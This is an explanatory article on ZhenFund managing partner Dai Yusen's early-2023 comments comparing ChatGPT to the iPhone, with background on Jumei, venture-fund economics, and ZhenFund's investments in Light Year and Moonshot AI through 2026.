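# Dai Yusen's early reading of ChatGPT and ZhenFund's AI investments of 2023

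## Dai Yusen, ZhenFund and Chinese venture capital when ChatGPT appeared

Dai Yusen is a managing partner of ZhenFund, a Beijing venture capital firm that invests in companies at or near their founding. In early 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Dai compared its arrival to that of the iPhone. He was a former founder who had already been through one technology boom, and his firm made its money by investing early in such booms. ZhenFund later backed several Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot AI.

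### From Stanford to Jumei to ZhenFund

Dai graduated in industrial engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2008 and then studied management science and engineering at Stanford for a year, according to Jumei's *Form F-1* (2014), the filing a foreign company makes before selling shares in the United States. At 22 he dropped out and returned to China with a partner to start a company. Their business model was "far from reliable", he recalls on ZhenFund's website, and every well-known venture capitalist they met turned them down except Bob Xu, who gave them $200,000. The project failed six months later.

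With RMB 300,000 left, about $44,000 at the time, the founders tried again with Jumei, an online cosmetics shop. Leo Ou Chen was chief executive and Dai ran products. The site opened in March 2010, and net revenue grew from $21.8 million in 2011 to $483 million in 2013, on only about $13 million from private investors. Jumei launched a mobile version in May 2012, and by the first quarter of 2014 it accounted for about 49% of sales by value. Dai was drawing on this experience when he used the mobile internet as a comparison in 2023.

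Jumei listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 16 May 2014. Jumei (2014) announced a price of $22 a share and proceeds of about $245 million. Ausick (2014) reported in *Jumei IPO a Winner, Bodes Well for Alibaba* that this price valued the company at about $3.3 billion, and the shares opened at $27.30. ZhenFund puts the company's value at listing at $4 billion, roughly what the opening price implies.

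Then the shares fell for years. Reports that outside merchants were selling counterfeits on the site did lasting damage to the business. In February 2016 Chen, Dai and the venture firm Sequoia Capital offered to buy the company back at $7 a share, less than a third of the listing price, and drew criticism for offering too little. By the time they gave up in November 2017, the shares had dropped to about half that offer, according to Caixin's *E-commerce Firm Jumei Scraps Privatization Plan* (2017). Chen returned in January 2020 with a bid worth $2 per original share, about 91% below the listing price (Liao, 2020, *Chinese E-Retailer Jumei CEO Offers 10% of IPO Price to Privatize Firm*). Jumei left the exchange that April with a market value of $227 million (Liao, 2020, *Chinese Beauty E-Tailer Jumei Youpin Exits NYSE at a Discount*).

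Dai had moved to ZhenFund in 2017 because, he says, Xu and the firm had been his "mentors and family" through the highs and lows. Jumei had taken advantage of the move to smartphones about as well as a young retailer could, but it still lost nearly all of its market value. A platform shift, a change in the basic technology on which new products are built, gives startups an opening but does not determine which of them will still be worth anything ten years later.

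### How ZhenFund makes money

Bob Xu and Victor Wang founded ZhenFund in 2011. Both were former teachers who had helped build the English-tutoring company New Oriental. The firm counts Anna Fang as a third founder, while The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, describes her as an early hire. CompassList's *ZhenFund* and Asia Society's *Victor Wang* also list Sequoia Capital China as a founder. Xu had been investing on his own since 2006, when New Oriental listed in New York, so he could back Dai before the firm existed.

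By June 2016 ZhenFund had invested in more than 300 companies, and Reuters' *China's biggest angel fund bets on boom led by young consumers* described it as the country's largest angel investment fund. Such funds invest in angel rounds, in which companies first sell shares to outside investors. In December 2023 The Wire China reported that the firm had about $1 billion in assets and 571 active investments. Most of the money in such a fund belongs to outside backers called limited partners, and ZhenFund's include the internet company Tencent.

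Suppose a venture fund pays $1 million for a tenth of a new company, which implies a valuation of $10 million for the whole company. If the company later raises money by selling new shares and the fund buys none, the fund's percentage shrinks, which investors call dilution. After two more rounds, each giving new investors a fifth of the company, the fund's 10% stake has become 6.4%. If the company then lists at $1 billion, that stake is worth $64 million, enough to cover 64 investments of the original size.

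In August 2013 ZhenFund and another firm put a few million yuan into DeepGlint, a facial recognition startup. Fang and Xu had sent its founder, Yong Zhao, money for a plane ticket back to China when he was a researcher at Google. DeepGlint listed in Shanghai in March 2022, eight and a half years after ZhenFund's first investment, at a value of around $1.2 billion. ZhenFund, which had invested again in 2017, still held 6%, worth about $72 million on paper.

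Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, argue that a startup's chances of success are low, extremely skewed and "unknowable until an investment is made". According to Thought Economics' article of the same title, they found that about 55% of the startups that took venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while around 6% returned more than five times the money and produced over half of the gross return. Their best-known example is Google, in which Sequoia invested $12.5 million in 1999. Kerr and colleagues write that the stake was worth over $4 billion by 2005, 320 times its cost, and that Google's success had been far from certain in 1999.

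Investors at the earliest stage cannot know which company will be the one in twenty, and there is often no revenue and sometimes no product to assess, so they judge the founders. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists and found that they rate the management team as somewhat more important than the product or technology. Xu's investment in Dai is an extreme case, since the plan he funded failed within six months and the founders went on to build Jumei.

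Timing also matters, mainly because it affects price. An investor who enters a field after everyone else has noticed it pays a higher valuation for the same stake, and needs a larger success to earn the same multiple. Few investors manage all this well, and about 90% of those in early-stage venture do worse after fees than a fund that tracks the Nasdaq index, according to CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026).

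A fund that expects most of its investments to fail loses little by backing a new technology that comes to nothing, and much more by ignoring one that turns out to matter. Its partners therefore have good reason to lean towards optimism in their predictions, whatever they privately think the odds are.

### Large language models and the companies around them

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out many other language tasks. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and after each attempt a procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct word more likely. In *AI时代的创业和投资机会在哪里?* ("Where are the startup and investment opportunities in the age of AI?"), Zhang Yu traces the sequence of releases from GPT-3, a 2020 general-purpose model with more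 than 100 billion parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million active users in under three months. GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, followed in March 2023.

The word "general" caught investors' attention. Xia Ling, a partner at the Chinese venture firm Mingshi Capital, explained why in Liu Yanqiu's February 2023 article for the trade publication ChinaVenture, *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗?* ("Can ChatGPT raise tech investing from the dead?"). Earlier AI companies had to train a separate model for each task, so the more customers they won, the more they resembled contractors doing one project after another. A company with a single large model could use it for many tasks with little extra engineering. Ji Yichao, who had founded the search company Magi, said that the older methods also needed many hand-labelled examples, which were expensive, so AI companies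 crowded into a few rich fields such as finance and medicine. If one model could take on new tasks without retraining, AI companies might be able to serve the neglected fields too.

Investors sorted the resulting businesses into layers. Companies in the model layer, such as OpenAI, train large language models and sell access to them. Companies in the application layer, such as Jasper, an American company that built a writing tool on GPT-3, build products on their own or someone else's models. Midjourney fits both layers, since it trains its own image model and sells pictures directly to users. Many analysts also added a middle layer of firms whose tools make training cheaper or faster. Application companies tend to sell subscriptions, and investors track their annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate.

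A company that wants a model suited to its own purpose can fine-tune an existing one instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of data, such as a few thousand of the company's own customer-service conversations. An even cheaper option is prompt engineering, which means leaving the model as it is and writing careful instructions for it. Xia told Liu Yanqiu that few Chinese companies could develop a large model of their own, and that most either adapted open-source models or did prompt engineering.

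The reason was partly cost. Ji put one complete training run in the GPT-3 period at about $4 million, while Li estimated $1.4 million in *Fear of missing what?*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Even the higher figure understates the total, because a large model usually needs more than one run and answering users' questions is also expensive. Three runs at Ji's price would have used up nearly all the private money Jumei ever raised. An angel investor can fund the first months of an application company alone, but the same cheque buys only a small stake in a model company, and each of the many later funding rounds dilutes it.

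### The rush of February and March 2023

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, but people there found ways to use it. By mid-January they were talking about it as much as people in the West were, Gordon (2023) wrote from Hong Kong in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*. The rush to found companies began in February. On 13 February TechNode (2023) reported that Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, planned to build a Chinese version of OpenAI with $50 million of his own money. Big technology companies hurried to make announcements of their own. On 30 March TechNode (2023) published a who's who of the founders, and South China Morning Post coverage added Lee Kai-fu, the former head of Google China, who had announced an AI venture in mid-March. Caixin's *Chinese Internet Giants, AI Startups Rush to Jump on ChatGPT Bandwagon*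 (2023), published on 10 April, called the activity a gold rush.

In the previous two years, many of the same people had been excited about the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds for work and play, and Web3, meaning internet services built on cryptocurrency technology. TechNode reported that Wang had changed the line on his social media profile from "learning crypto" to "learning artificial intelligence". Liu Yanqiu first heard of ChatGPT in December and expected it to fade within weeks, as the metaverse and most other hot topics had. Instead, investors who used to look at consumer brands had all turned to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and which Chinese investors often called AIGC. Shares in the software company 360 rose by the daily limit a week after the company said its technology could do only slightly better than GPT-2, a model from 2019.

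The excitement came at a poor time for raising money. Venture investment in China was $7.4 billion in the first quarter of 2023, less than half the $15.1 billion of a year earlier, according to KPMG figures in Pension Policy International's *ChatGPT spurs interest of pensions and institutional investors in Chinese AI firms*. Irene Chu of KPMG said that investors were still cautious because so few companies were listing, and a listing is one of the main ways a fund turns its shares back into cash. Venture investment also fell worldwide, by 60%, but Chinese AI companies faced an American ban, imposed in October 2022, on exporting the most advanced AI chips to them. Training a large model depends on these chips.

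Li's article, published shortly after Wang's announcement, describes investors flying all over the country but signing few deals. They had completed 34 in all of 2022, apparently counting only generative AI, and just eight so far in 2023. Liu Dawei, who runs the venture fund Capital O, had written that ChatGPT signaled a revival of venture capital. He also told Li that funds were cautious and that a single investment in a large language model would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Xu Xiaoyu of AMINO Capital was spending much of her time on AI companies the firm had already backed, and it had made no new investments since the year before. Even with Wang, one investor told Liu Yanqiu, venture firms were only "taking a number", promising an amount without knowing how many shares it would buy.

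Some doubted that China had many AI companies worth investing in. An investor whom Liu Yanqiu calls Jack had looked at several Chinese AI art companies in 2022, been disappointed and invested in none. By February he was busy with renewable energy, and he wanted to know whether China had any decent companies in the ChatGPT wave. Others in the industry said only a handful of Chinese startups could build a large model.

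Liu Dawei had a different worry. "The best time to get in was when no one was paying attention," he told Li, adding that once a field is all hype, the good companies are gone. People were already raising much the same objection with Wang, asking why he had waited until ChatGPT was at its most popular to come forward.

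## What Dai said about ChatGPT in early 2023

Dai's fullest remarks on ChatGPT appear in Liu Yanqiu's ChinaVenture article, which the news site Huxiu republished. The article dates from the second half of February 2023. It came after Wang Huiwen's announcement, which *Meituan Co-Founder Rushes to ChatGPT Trend, Investing USD 50 Million to Start* (Yang, 2023) dates to 11 February, and it describes developers' access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened on 1 March, as still to come. Liu quotes Dai directly on the size of the change, the timing and the bubble, but paraphrases most of his views on how the industry would be organised, so the exact wording there may not be his. Dai's remarks in the article concern business and do not address AI safety.

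### The first two months after the iPhone

Dai told Liu Yanqiu that large language models might matter as much as the mobile internet. He thought people could feel the effects of this wave more than they could with the metaverse or Web3, and that the changes would be clearer and longer-lasting. He also pointed out that big companies in China and the United States were all committing fully to the technology. That is weaker evidence, since big companies had spent heavily on the metaverse too.

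Two partners at Sequoia in the United States had already compared large models to smartphones in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They wrote that the models would lead to a wave of new applications, much as the phone's camera, GPS and network connection had. At an internal meeting, Dai asked colleagues to think back to when Steve Jobs had just released the iPhone, and said that no venture fund at that time could have had too many people looking at mobile projects. Liu Yanqiu describes ZhenFund's attitude as "all-in".

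When the journalist asked whether founders like Wang were arriving late, Dai replied that nobody would call someone late for entering two months after the iPhone. He thought the industry was at a similarly early point in a cycle that would last 10 to 20 years.

Dai's answer gives founders good reason to think that early 2023 was not too late, but his timetable, taken literally, leaves open the possibility that it was too early. Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007 but didn't open its App Store until July 2008, so someone who started an app company two months after the launch had no official way to sell an iPhone app for almost another year. Instagram, Dai's example of a winner, appeared in October 2010. On the same schedule, an AI equivalent would have arrived around the spring of 2026.

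Dai expected a bubble but did not see it as a reason to stay out. He said that people overestimate a new technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term, and that very high valuations and wild stories were normal. The Chinese word for a bubble also means foam, and Dai predicted that more "beer" would be left this time when the foam settled, whereas some earlier bubbles had left none.

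This may be right about the technology and still be of limited use to an investor who pays too much. The journalist Liu Yanqiu was also wary, writing that the reasons, the enthusiasm and even the questions and answers about timing were exactly the same as in the internet investment stories of a few years before.

### Useful at 80 points

Dai made the commercial case for generative AI by comparing it with self-driving cars. Investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into self-driving, he said, yet the technology had a fairly narrow use and needed very high accuracy to be usable at all. Generated text and pictures had many more uses, and plenty of these did not require much accuracy. In Liu Yanqiu's paraphrase, there were many opportunities a company could pursue once the technology had reached "80 points". Such a company can start selling while its technology is still flawed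 and have revenue years before a self-driving company does.

A made-up example shows why errors matter much less in image generation than in driving. Suppose an image generator produces a usable picture 80% of the time. If failures are independent, a user who asks for four pictures will get at least one usable one with probability 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and can throw the bad ones away. Now suppose a car handles each situation correctly 99.9% of the time and meets 1,000 situations on a journey. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

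The argument works only where users can recognise a failure. Anyone can see that a picture has gone wrong, and a marketing manager can probably tell whether an advertisement is good. But someone who asks a medical or legal question often can't judge the answer, and in those fields an 80-point product may be worse than none. The opportunities Dai described were real, but they excluded a lot of the most valuable work.

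Dai said facial recognition, a typical product of the previous AI boom, went mainly to organisations. Ordinary people had little chance to try it, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT and Midjourney. Like earlier internet hits, he said, these products were easy to start using, surprised people and spread quickly.

Selling directly to consumers would also have avoided a problem that Ji Yichao, the founder of Magi, described in the same article. Chinese business customers tend to demand customised software installed on their own machines from the day an AI company opens. The sales team then ends up running the company, and the engineers get stuck on one project.

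### Assistants, search engines and Jasper

Dai suggested a personal assistant as a first product, one that responds quickly and knows something about every trade without being very precise. This fits the 80-point argument well. The description also nearly fits ChatGPT, so a startup building such an assistant outside China would have competed with OpenAI from the start. In China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, the likelier rivals were the big Chinese technology companies.

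Dai was more cautious about search. You.com and Perplexity AI had already released search engines that could converse or summarise results, but he thought it was too early for AI to overturn the search engine. ChatGPT could not do calculations and gave a lot of wrong information. He said that generative AI was for generating, and that retrieving information was a very different task. His caution fits the rest of his argument, because people who search for a fact usually don't know it and so can't discard the bad answers.

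Dai has a reasonable case on timing. Google began placing AI-written summaries above its ordinary results in the United States in May 2024, and OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT that October, more than a year and a half after the interview. Google adopting the technology is also different from a startup overturning Google. Dai's distinction between generating and retrieving holds up less well, since these products retrieve relevant web pages and then use a model to write an answer from them.

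Dai recalled that many of the first iPhone apps were merely fun and did not last. Most photo-filter apps disappeared, while Instagram won. According to Liu Yanqiu's paraphrase, he thought an application could grow large if it held on to something, such as users' assets, data or a brand. A filter is easy to replace, but someone who leaves Instagram gives up years of pictures and all their followers. Dai added that founders who start early gain experience that helps them in later attempts, as his failed first project had helped him with Jumei. An investor benefits from this only if its stake carries over to the later attempt.

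Dai cited the writing tool Jasper as evidence that applications could make money. It had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which he considered preliminary proof that the business model worked. Li wrote in *Words of wisdom* that Jasper had 70,000 paying users and a valuation of $1.5 billion. These figures imply annual revenue of about $1,400 per paying user and a valuation of 15 times revenue, though they may come from slightly different dates.

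Jasper's customers were clearly willing to pay, but it was much less clear that they would stay. Annual recurring revenue does not reflect the cost of running the product or the number of customers about to cancel. Jasper also had close competitors. In late February ZhenFund's investment team published a list of 37 AI application companies. According to the list, more than 100,000 teams used Jasper, but it also included the writing tools Rytr, Copy.ai, Writesonic and Lex. The investment team had collected another 87 AI tools that had appeared between 14 and 21 February. By the standard Dai set with Instagram, what mattered was what Jasper kept that a customer could not get from a rival or from ChatGPT, and its revenue in early 2023 could not show that.

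### Models as a public cloud

Dai thought the AI industry might develop as the internet had, into platforms with applications built on them. He acknowledged that large models might not be the final form of language models. But if they continued to grow, each generation would need more data, computing power and money, and the model business might resemble the public cloud, in which companies rent computing from a provider's data centres instead of buying machines. Application companies would fine-tune the shared models for their own fields. In Liu Yanqiu's paraphrase, such a model business would have a great deal of room to grow and strong barriers to competitors.

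Few people seemed to know how high the barriers already were. In a set of slides titled *ChatGPT*, Lin Huiwen, a colleague of Dai's at ZhenFund, put the cost of GPT-3 at $15 million in two places and $12 million in another. Li's estimate for a single training run was about a tenth as much. Lin listed openings in tools for training and managing models, and in applications such as better customer-service bots, machine translation and specialised AI that learns from feedback in one field. Lin also warned investors that the spread of large models would raise the cost of starting a company, so founders would have to be good at raising money. Training costs would also keep rising, so founders would need commercial ability as well.

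This points to a tension in Dai's position, because high costs protect model companies that have already paid them but keep out the new companies that ZhenFund invests in. Li reported that, because of the cost, people saw foundation models as a business for big technology companies. The comparison with the public cloud isn't reassuring either, since a few giants dominate that market. One person in the industry told Liu Yanqiu that the best candidates to develop original models in China were large companies such as Baidu and ByteDance and state-backed research institutes. Xia Ling of Mingshi Capital disagreed and expected several model companies to come out of startups as well.

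Dai's view can be consistent if the barriers are still rising. An investor could then back a startup before the barriers shut out newcomers, and the startup might end up protected by them. But it would have to raise very large sums quickly, which would dilute its existing shareholders. Dai does not make this argument in the article.

On 3 March, ZhenFund published a translation of Pullen (2023), *I Got Early Access to ChatGPT API and then Pushed It*, with an introductory note by Dai. OpenAI had begun charging developers $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), a tenth of the price of its earlier davinci model. It also said it had cut the cost of ChatGPT by 90% since December. Dai recalled that, when ChatGPT came out, someone had calculated that a conversation cost too much to compete with a Google search. He compared the fall in cost with Moore's law and with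 Wright's law, under which costs drop by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. He ended by telling readers that the future is faster than they think and that they should jump in.

Pullen explains that every new message in a chat also resends all the earlier ones. If each question and answer together take 200 tokens, the tenth exchange involves 2,000 tokens, and the whole conversation uses 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 11,000. That cost about 22 cents at the old price and 2.2 cents at the new one. The comparison with Moore's law understates the change, since a halving every 18 months would lower costs by only about 11% in three months. But one company's price cut over one winter is weak evidence for a law.

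Training costs can rise while prices for use fall, because a company pays for training once per model and charges for every use. But lower prices make the cloud comparison less attractive for model companies, because they earn less per request. Lower prices help application companies and all of their competitors.

Pullen had run into this problem as chief executive of Buildt, a search tool for computer code. He had hesitated to add a chatbot because people might dismiss the product as ChatGPT inside a code editor. He decided it was worth doing because Buildt could give the model access to a customer's entire codebase, which ChatGPT did not have. This is close to Dai's point about assets. However, the interface accepted only 4,000 tokens at a time, and code search results could use up much of that. Allen Zhu, another Chinese investor, was more pessimistic and said in an interview published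 by Huawei that startups could add very little value to ChatGPT.

### Chips, engineers and products

Mi Lei, founding partner of the Chinese venture firm CAS Star, was if anything more excited about the technology than Dai. He told Liu Yanqiu that it might bring more drastic change than the mobile internet had. But he objected that the American export ban had cut China off from the chips, and he compared this to Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which aliens use particles to block human science. He also thought that ChatGPT had succeeded mostly because of huge amounts of computing power and data, with little progress in algorithms, and that this approach might reach a limit. He considered a breakthrough in Chinese AI chips more important than another large model.

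Dai does not answer this objection in the article. It is strongest against new companies building their own models, since fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing power. But Chinese applications would still need a good model to build on, and most could not count on OpenAI's. There was some evidence against the objection. Zhipu, a startup from a Tsinghua University laboratory, had trained GLM-130B on nearly 1,000 A100s, Nvidia chips that the ban covered. Mi's own firm had invested in Zhipu in 2019. Liu Yanqiu thought GLM-130B was probably the only open-source Chinese-English model comparable to GPT-3. But Zhipu admitted that ChatGPT was a generation ahead, and one person in the industry thought China needed two to three years to catch up.

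Xia thought finding the right people was the main difficulty. He said money was less of a problem because training a model cost far less in China than at OpenAI. In his view, academic researchers tend to maximise one thing, such as the number of parameters, whereas building a usable model requires trading off cost, scale and efficiency, which very few people in Chinese AI could do. Ji made a similar point, attributing about 60% of ChatGPT's success to engineering and 40% to algorithms and technology. If they were right, money alone would not be enough to overcome the barriers Dai described. This is less of a problem for a firm like ZhenFund, which chooses companies largely by their founders, if it can find the right founders.

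Jack's complaint about Chinese AI art companies counts more directly against the application layer. He told Liu Yanqiu that he did not mind their using open-source models such as Stable Diffusion, but that their products were poor and falling further behind Midjourney. All of these companies could use a capable model for free, so lack of access was not holding them back. Jack had seen only one category, but Xia was about as critical of the others. He said a young company needed either excellent engineering or a deep understanding of what users wanted, and that most Chinese companies had neither.

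Dai was more hopeful. He said the AI companies ZhenFund had already funded were all adopting the new technology. On the afternoon of the interview, he was due to meet the founder of an AI company worth over $1 billion who was considering switching entirely to large models. This is evidence that founders were interested, but it does not address Jack's complaint about the products.

### After GPT-4

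OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after both the interview and Dai's note on prices, so neither contains his opinion of it. ZhenFund's *ZhenNews* lists a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, dated 17 March. On 30 March, his colleagues on the investment team summarised a Microsoft study of the model in *The Most Detailed Full-Text Translation! Microsoft's 155-page Project Reveals GPT-4 Superpowers* (2023).

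Some of the study's findings are relevant to Dai's doubts about search. GPT-4 was much better at mathematics than earlier models, though still far from expert level, and it could choose and use outside tools after reading a description of them. A model that can use a calculator or look something up does not have to rely on its own memory. According to ZhenFund's summary, GPT-4 also did better than people on 100 new programming problems when it had five attempts at each, but it failed a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because it did not plan ahead. ZhenFund's team wrote the summary, and no 2023 comment on GPT-4 by Dai himself has been found.

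In June Dai opened a 36-hour hackathon in which 33 teams built AI games. ZhenFund's *Unlocking Innovation* (2023) reports that he described how games had helped bring personal computers and mobile devices to the general public. He asked the teams what an "AI native" game would be, meaning one that could not exist without the new technology and was perhaps 100 times better to play. Games suit his 80-point argument unusually well, since a character who gets a fact wrong does little harm and may even make the game more fun.

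## The companies ZhenFund backed: Light Year, Moonshot AI and application startups

ZhenFund has backed both companies that train large models and companies that build products on them. Its website credits Dai with backing Wang Huiwen of Light Year and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, who both set out to train their own models. His colleagues led several of the firm's best-known investments in applications.

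### Light Year

Wang's company, Light Year (光年之外), lasted about four months as an independent business. In February 2023, Wang invested $50 million for a 25% stake, which valued the company at $200 million. He said several leading venture firms planned to join the next round. Gao named ZhenFund and Source Code Capital among them in *Former co-founder of Meituan enters the AI field*. None of the firms had signed a contract. Gao gave the planned total as $2.3 billion, apparently a slip for $230 million.

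By early June Wang had raised about that much. TechNode (2023) reported that Source Code had put in $80 million, Tencent $50 million, and 5Y Capital and Su Hua, the founder of the video app Kuaishou, $40 million each. Other investors would have put in the remaining $20 million or so. TechNode did not list ZhenFund, but it may have been one of these smaller investors, since its website names Wang among the founders Dai has backed. How much it invested, and when, is not public.

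Light Year had not released a product when Wang gave up his remaining posts at Meituan on 26 June, citing poor health (Yicai Global, *China's Meituan Buys Co-Founder's AI Startup for USD285 Million*, 2023). Three days later Meituan agreed to buy the whole company. According to its stock exchange filing, *Connected Transactions* (2023), Meituan paid $233.7 million in cash for the shares and took on RMB 366.9 million (about $50 million) of debt. Wang held 76.7% of the shares and received nothing for them. Meituan set the price with reference to Light Year's net cash of about $285 million. In effect, it paid for the cash and got the rest of the company for almost nothing, including about 70 staff and OneFlow, a model developer that Light Year had bought that spring.

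HongShan, the former Sequoia Capital China, had paid $28 million in May for 2.44% of Light Year. This implies a valuation of about $1.15 billion, a more than fivefold rise in three months. Meituan paid HongShan the same $28 million for its shares and returned the $5 million that Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, had invested. TechNode (2023) described the whole cash payment as a refund to investors. If ZhenFund was a shareholder, it probably recovered its money but made no profit.

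Li (2023), in *Meituan Settles Biggest AIGC Deal in China*, called the takeover a bailout. That seems a little strong, because Light Year apparently had enough cash to repay its investors without Meituan. The investors were lucky mainly because Wang had spent so little. An investor who chooses companies by their founders has little left when the founder leaves, and if Wang had left a year later, much of the money would probably have been spent on chips and salaries.

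### Recurrent AI and Moonshot's first round

ZhenFund had known Yang Zhilin since well before ChatGPT. In 2016 Yang co-founded Recurrent AI, which uses language and speech technology to help companies' sales teams. AI Technology Review's *The Rise of Moonshot from the Perspective of China's LLMs* lists ZhenFund and Sequoia Capital China among Recurrent AI's investors. Yang left in early 2023 to start Moonshot AI.

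Sources disagree about when Moonshot first raised money. AI Technology Review dates the round to April 2023, just after the split from Recurrent AI, and gives a valuation of $300 million after it. ION Analytics' *Deal focus* places an angel round with HongShan, Monolith Management and ZhenFund four months before a second round in October, which would put it in June. ION Analytics also reports that Yang opened the company to outside investors in May. Liu Yi, chairman of the medical device maker Andon Health, told 21st Century Business Herald in *九安医疗刘毅连投七轮月之暗面* (2026) ("Andon Health's Liu Yi invests in seven straight rounds of Moonshot AI") that his team had looked at all the large-model companies in June and picked Yang's.

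Both dates may be right. Yang could have agreed terms in April with investors who already knew him from Recurrent AI, such as ZhenFund and HongShan, and brought in the others by June.

The price was very high for an angel round. At a $300 million valuation, $1 million buys a third of one percent of the company. Moonshot had about 20 employees and no model. ZhenFund could not use its usual method of taking a sizeable share of a company no other investor wants, because companies like Moonshot were in high demand by the spring of 2023.

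### Why Dai backed Yang

No explanation of the investment by Dai from 2023 has come to light. The closest is a second-hand account from April 2026, in *Kimi's problem is not with its competitors, but with its starting point*, a column by Ermao for the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. Ermao wrote that Dai had praised Yang in an article and recalled that people at Tsinghua regarded him as the "god among gods". The remark fits a firm that invests in people, but it concerns Yang's reputation as a student and does not address whether Moonshot would beat its rivals. Moonshot was also already worth $18 billion when the column appeared.

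Yang's published research was unusually relevant. He was a lead author of Transformer-XL, which lets language models work with longer stretches of text, and of XLNet, which changed how models learn from text before fine-tuning. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* notes that both papers are heavily cited. He had also worked at Google and Meta. Dai may well have considered this background, but no source connects it to his decision.

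Moonshot's other early investors have explained their decisions more fully. Cao Xi of Monolith said that his firm had limited money and, before it met Yang, was ready to back no large-model company if it found none good enough. According to *"中国第二好"的投资人投了DeepSeek* ("China's 'second-best' investor has backed DeepSeek"; Zhu Jingyu and Liang Yingjie, 2026), Cao liked Yang's clear plan to pursue artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and to build consumer products on the way. Monolith has invested $30 million in Moonshot over time.

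Wang Xinyu of Long-Z, a Meituan-backed venture firm, told ION Analytics that he was impressed by Yang's grasp of AI, academic background and "genuine personality". Long-Z led the first part of the October 2023 round, which gave Meituan a link to a second model startup within four months of buying Light Year. By Wang's reasoning, Moonshot would have to pay for both good models and good products. He thought that a company with weak models would fail as models improved, even if its products were good, and that one with weak products would lose the support of customers and investors, however good its models were.

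### Zhu Xiaohu's case against model startups

Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu), managing partner of GSR Ventures, is the best-known Chinese critic of this kind of investment. At a forum in Beijing in 2025, he said that startups training their own foundation models were wasting resources and should use open-source ones such as DeepSeek's, as TMTPost reported in *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* (2025). If a good model is free, a startup that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training its own may gain only a short lead.

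Zhu also said that AI applications have no moat of their own and that a company has to build its barriers outside the AI, in specialised data, hardware or a close fit with how customers work. Dai held a similar view and wanted applications to hold on to users' assets, data or a brand.

Zhu is not a neutral judge of Moonshot. GSR invested in Recurrent AI, which he cited at the forum as an example of AI that makes money from businesses. He also speaks for investors who took Yang to arbitration over how he left to found Moonshot. In July 2026, *杨植麟"另起炉灶"之争* ("The dispute over Yang Zhilin's fresh start") in Beijing Business Today quoted a person close to Moonshot as saying that these investors had not believed in the company at first and now wanted its shares. Zhu replied that he did not care about the shares and mainly wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong, a former GSR partner who had joined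 Moonshot. His argument about the cost of models does not depend on who is right in this dispute.

Moonshot's early record went against Zhu's argument. After the October 2023 round, it released its first model and a chatbot called Kimi. Within five months it had increased the amount of text the model could handle from 200,000 Chinese characters to 2 million. Kimi crashed under a surge of users. In early 2024 Alibaba led a round of more than $1 billion at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion. By May its valuation was $3 billion before new money, and Sun (2024) reported that Tencent was joining as well.

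Events over the next year and a half fit Zhu's view better. China's large technology companies cut their prices in May 2024, and Ermao, citing the magazine Caijing, writes that gross margins on running models for customers fell from above 60% to below zero. DeepSeek released its free R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by more than 80% the next month, and Moonshot lowered its own prices in April. At the end of 2025 Moonshot's valuation stood at $4.3 billion, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元* ("Kimi's valuation soars to $30 billion"). That was only 43% more than in May 2024, and part of the increase was cash from new investors.

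In a letter to staff on the last day of 2025, Yang wrote that Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, and was in no hurry to go public. Ermao worried that the company was spending heavily both to improve its models and to get people to do their office work in its products. Companies such as Microsoft already had the office customers.

### Kimi K3 and the valuations of 2026

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Yang had spoken in 2024 of building a consumer app on the scale of WeChat, but more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue came from developers who pay to use its models in their own software, as TMTPost reported in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元* ("Kimi's valuation rises to $31.5 billion").

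In July it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 28 times as many as its first. Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. Technology shares fell around the world. Later that month the company raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, exceeding its target of $1 billion to $2 billion, and began seeking more at a valuation of $50 billion, according to ChinaTechNews's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

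Other Chinese model companies had done at least as well. In June, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) put Zhipu's value at $80 billion and reported that DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of $59 billion. An investor who followed Zhu's advice in 2025 and avoided all such companies missed very large gains. The advice was also incomplete, because startups can use a free model only if another company pays to train it.

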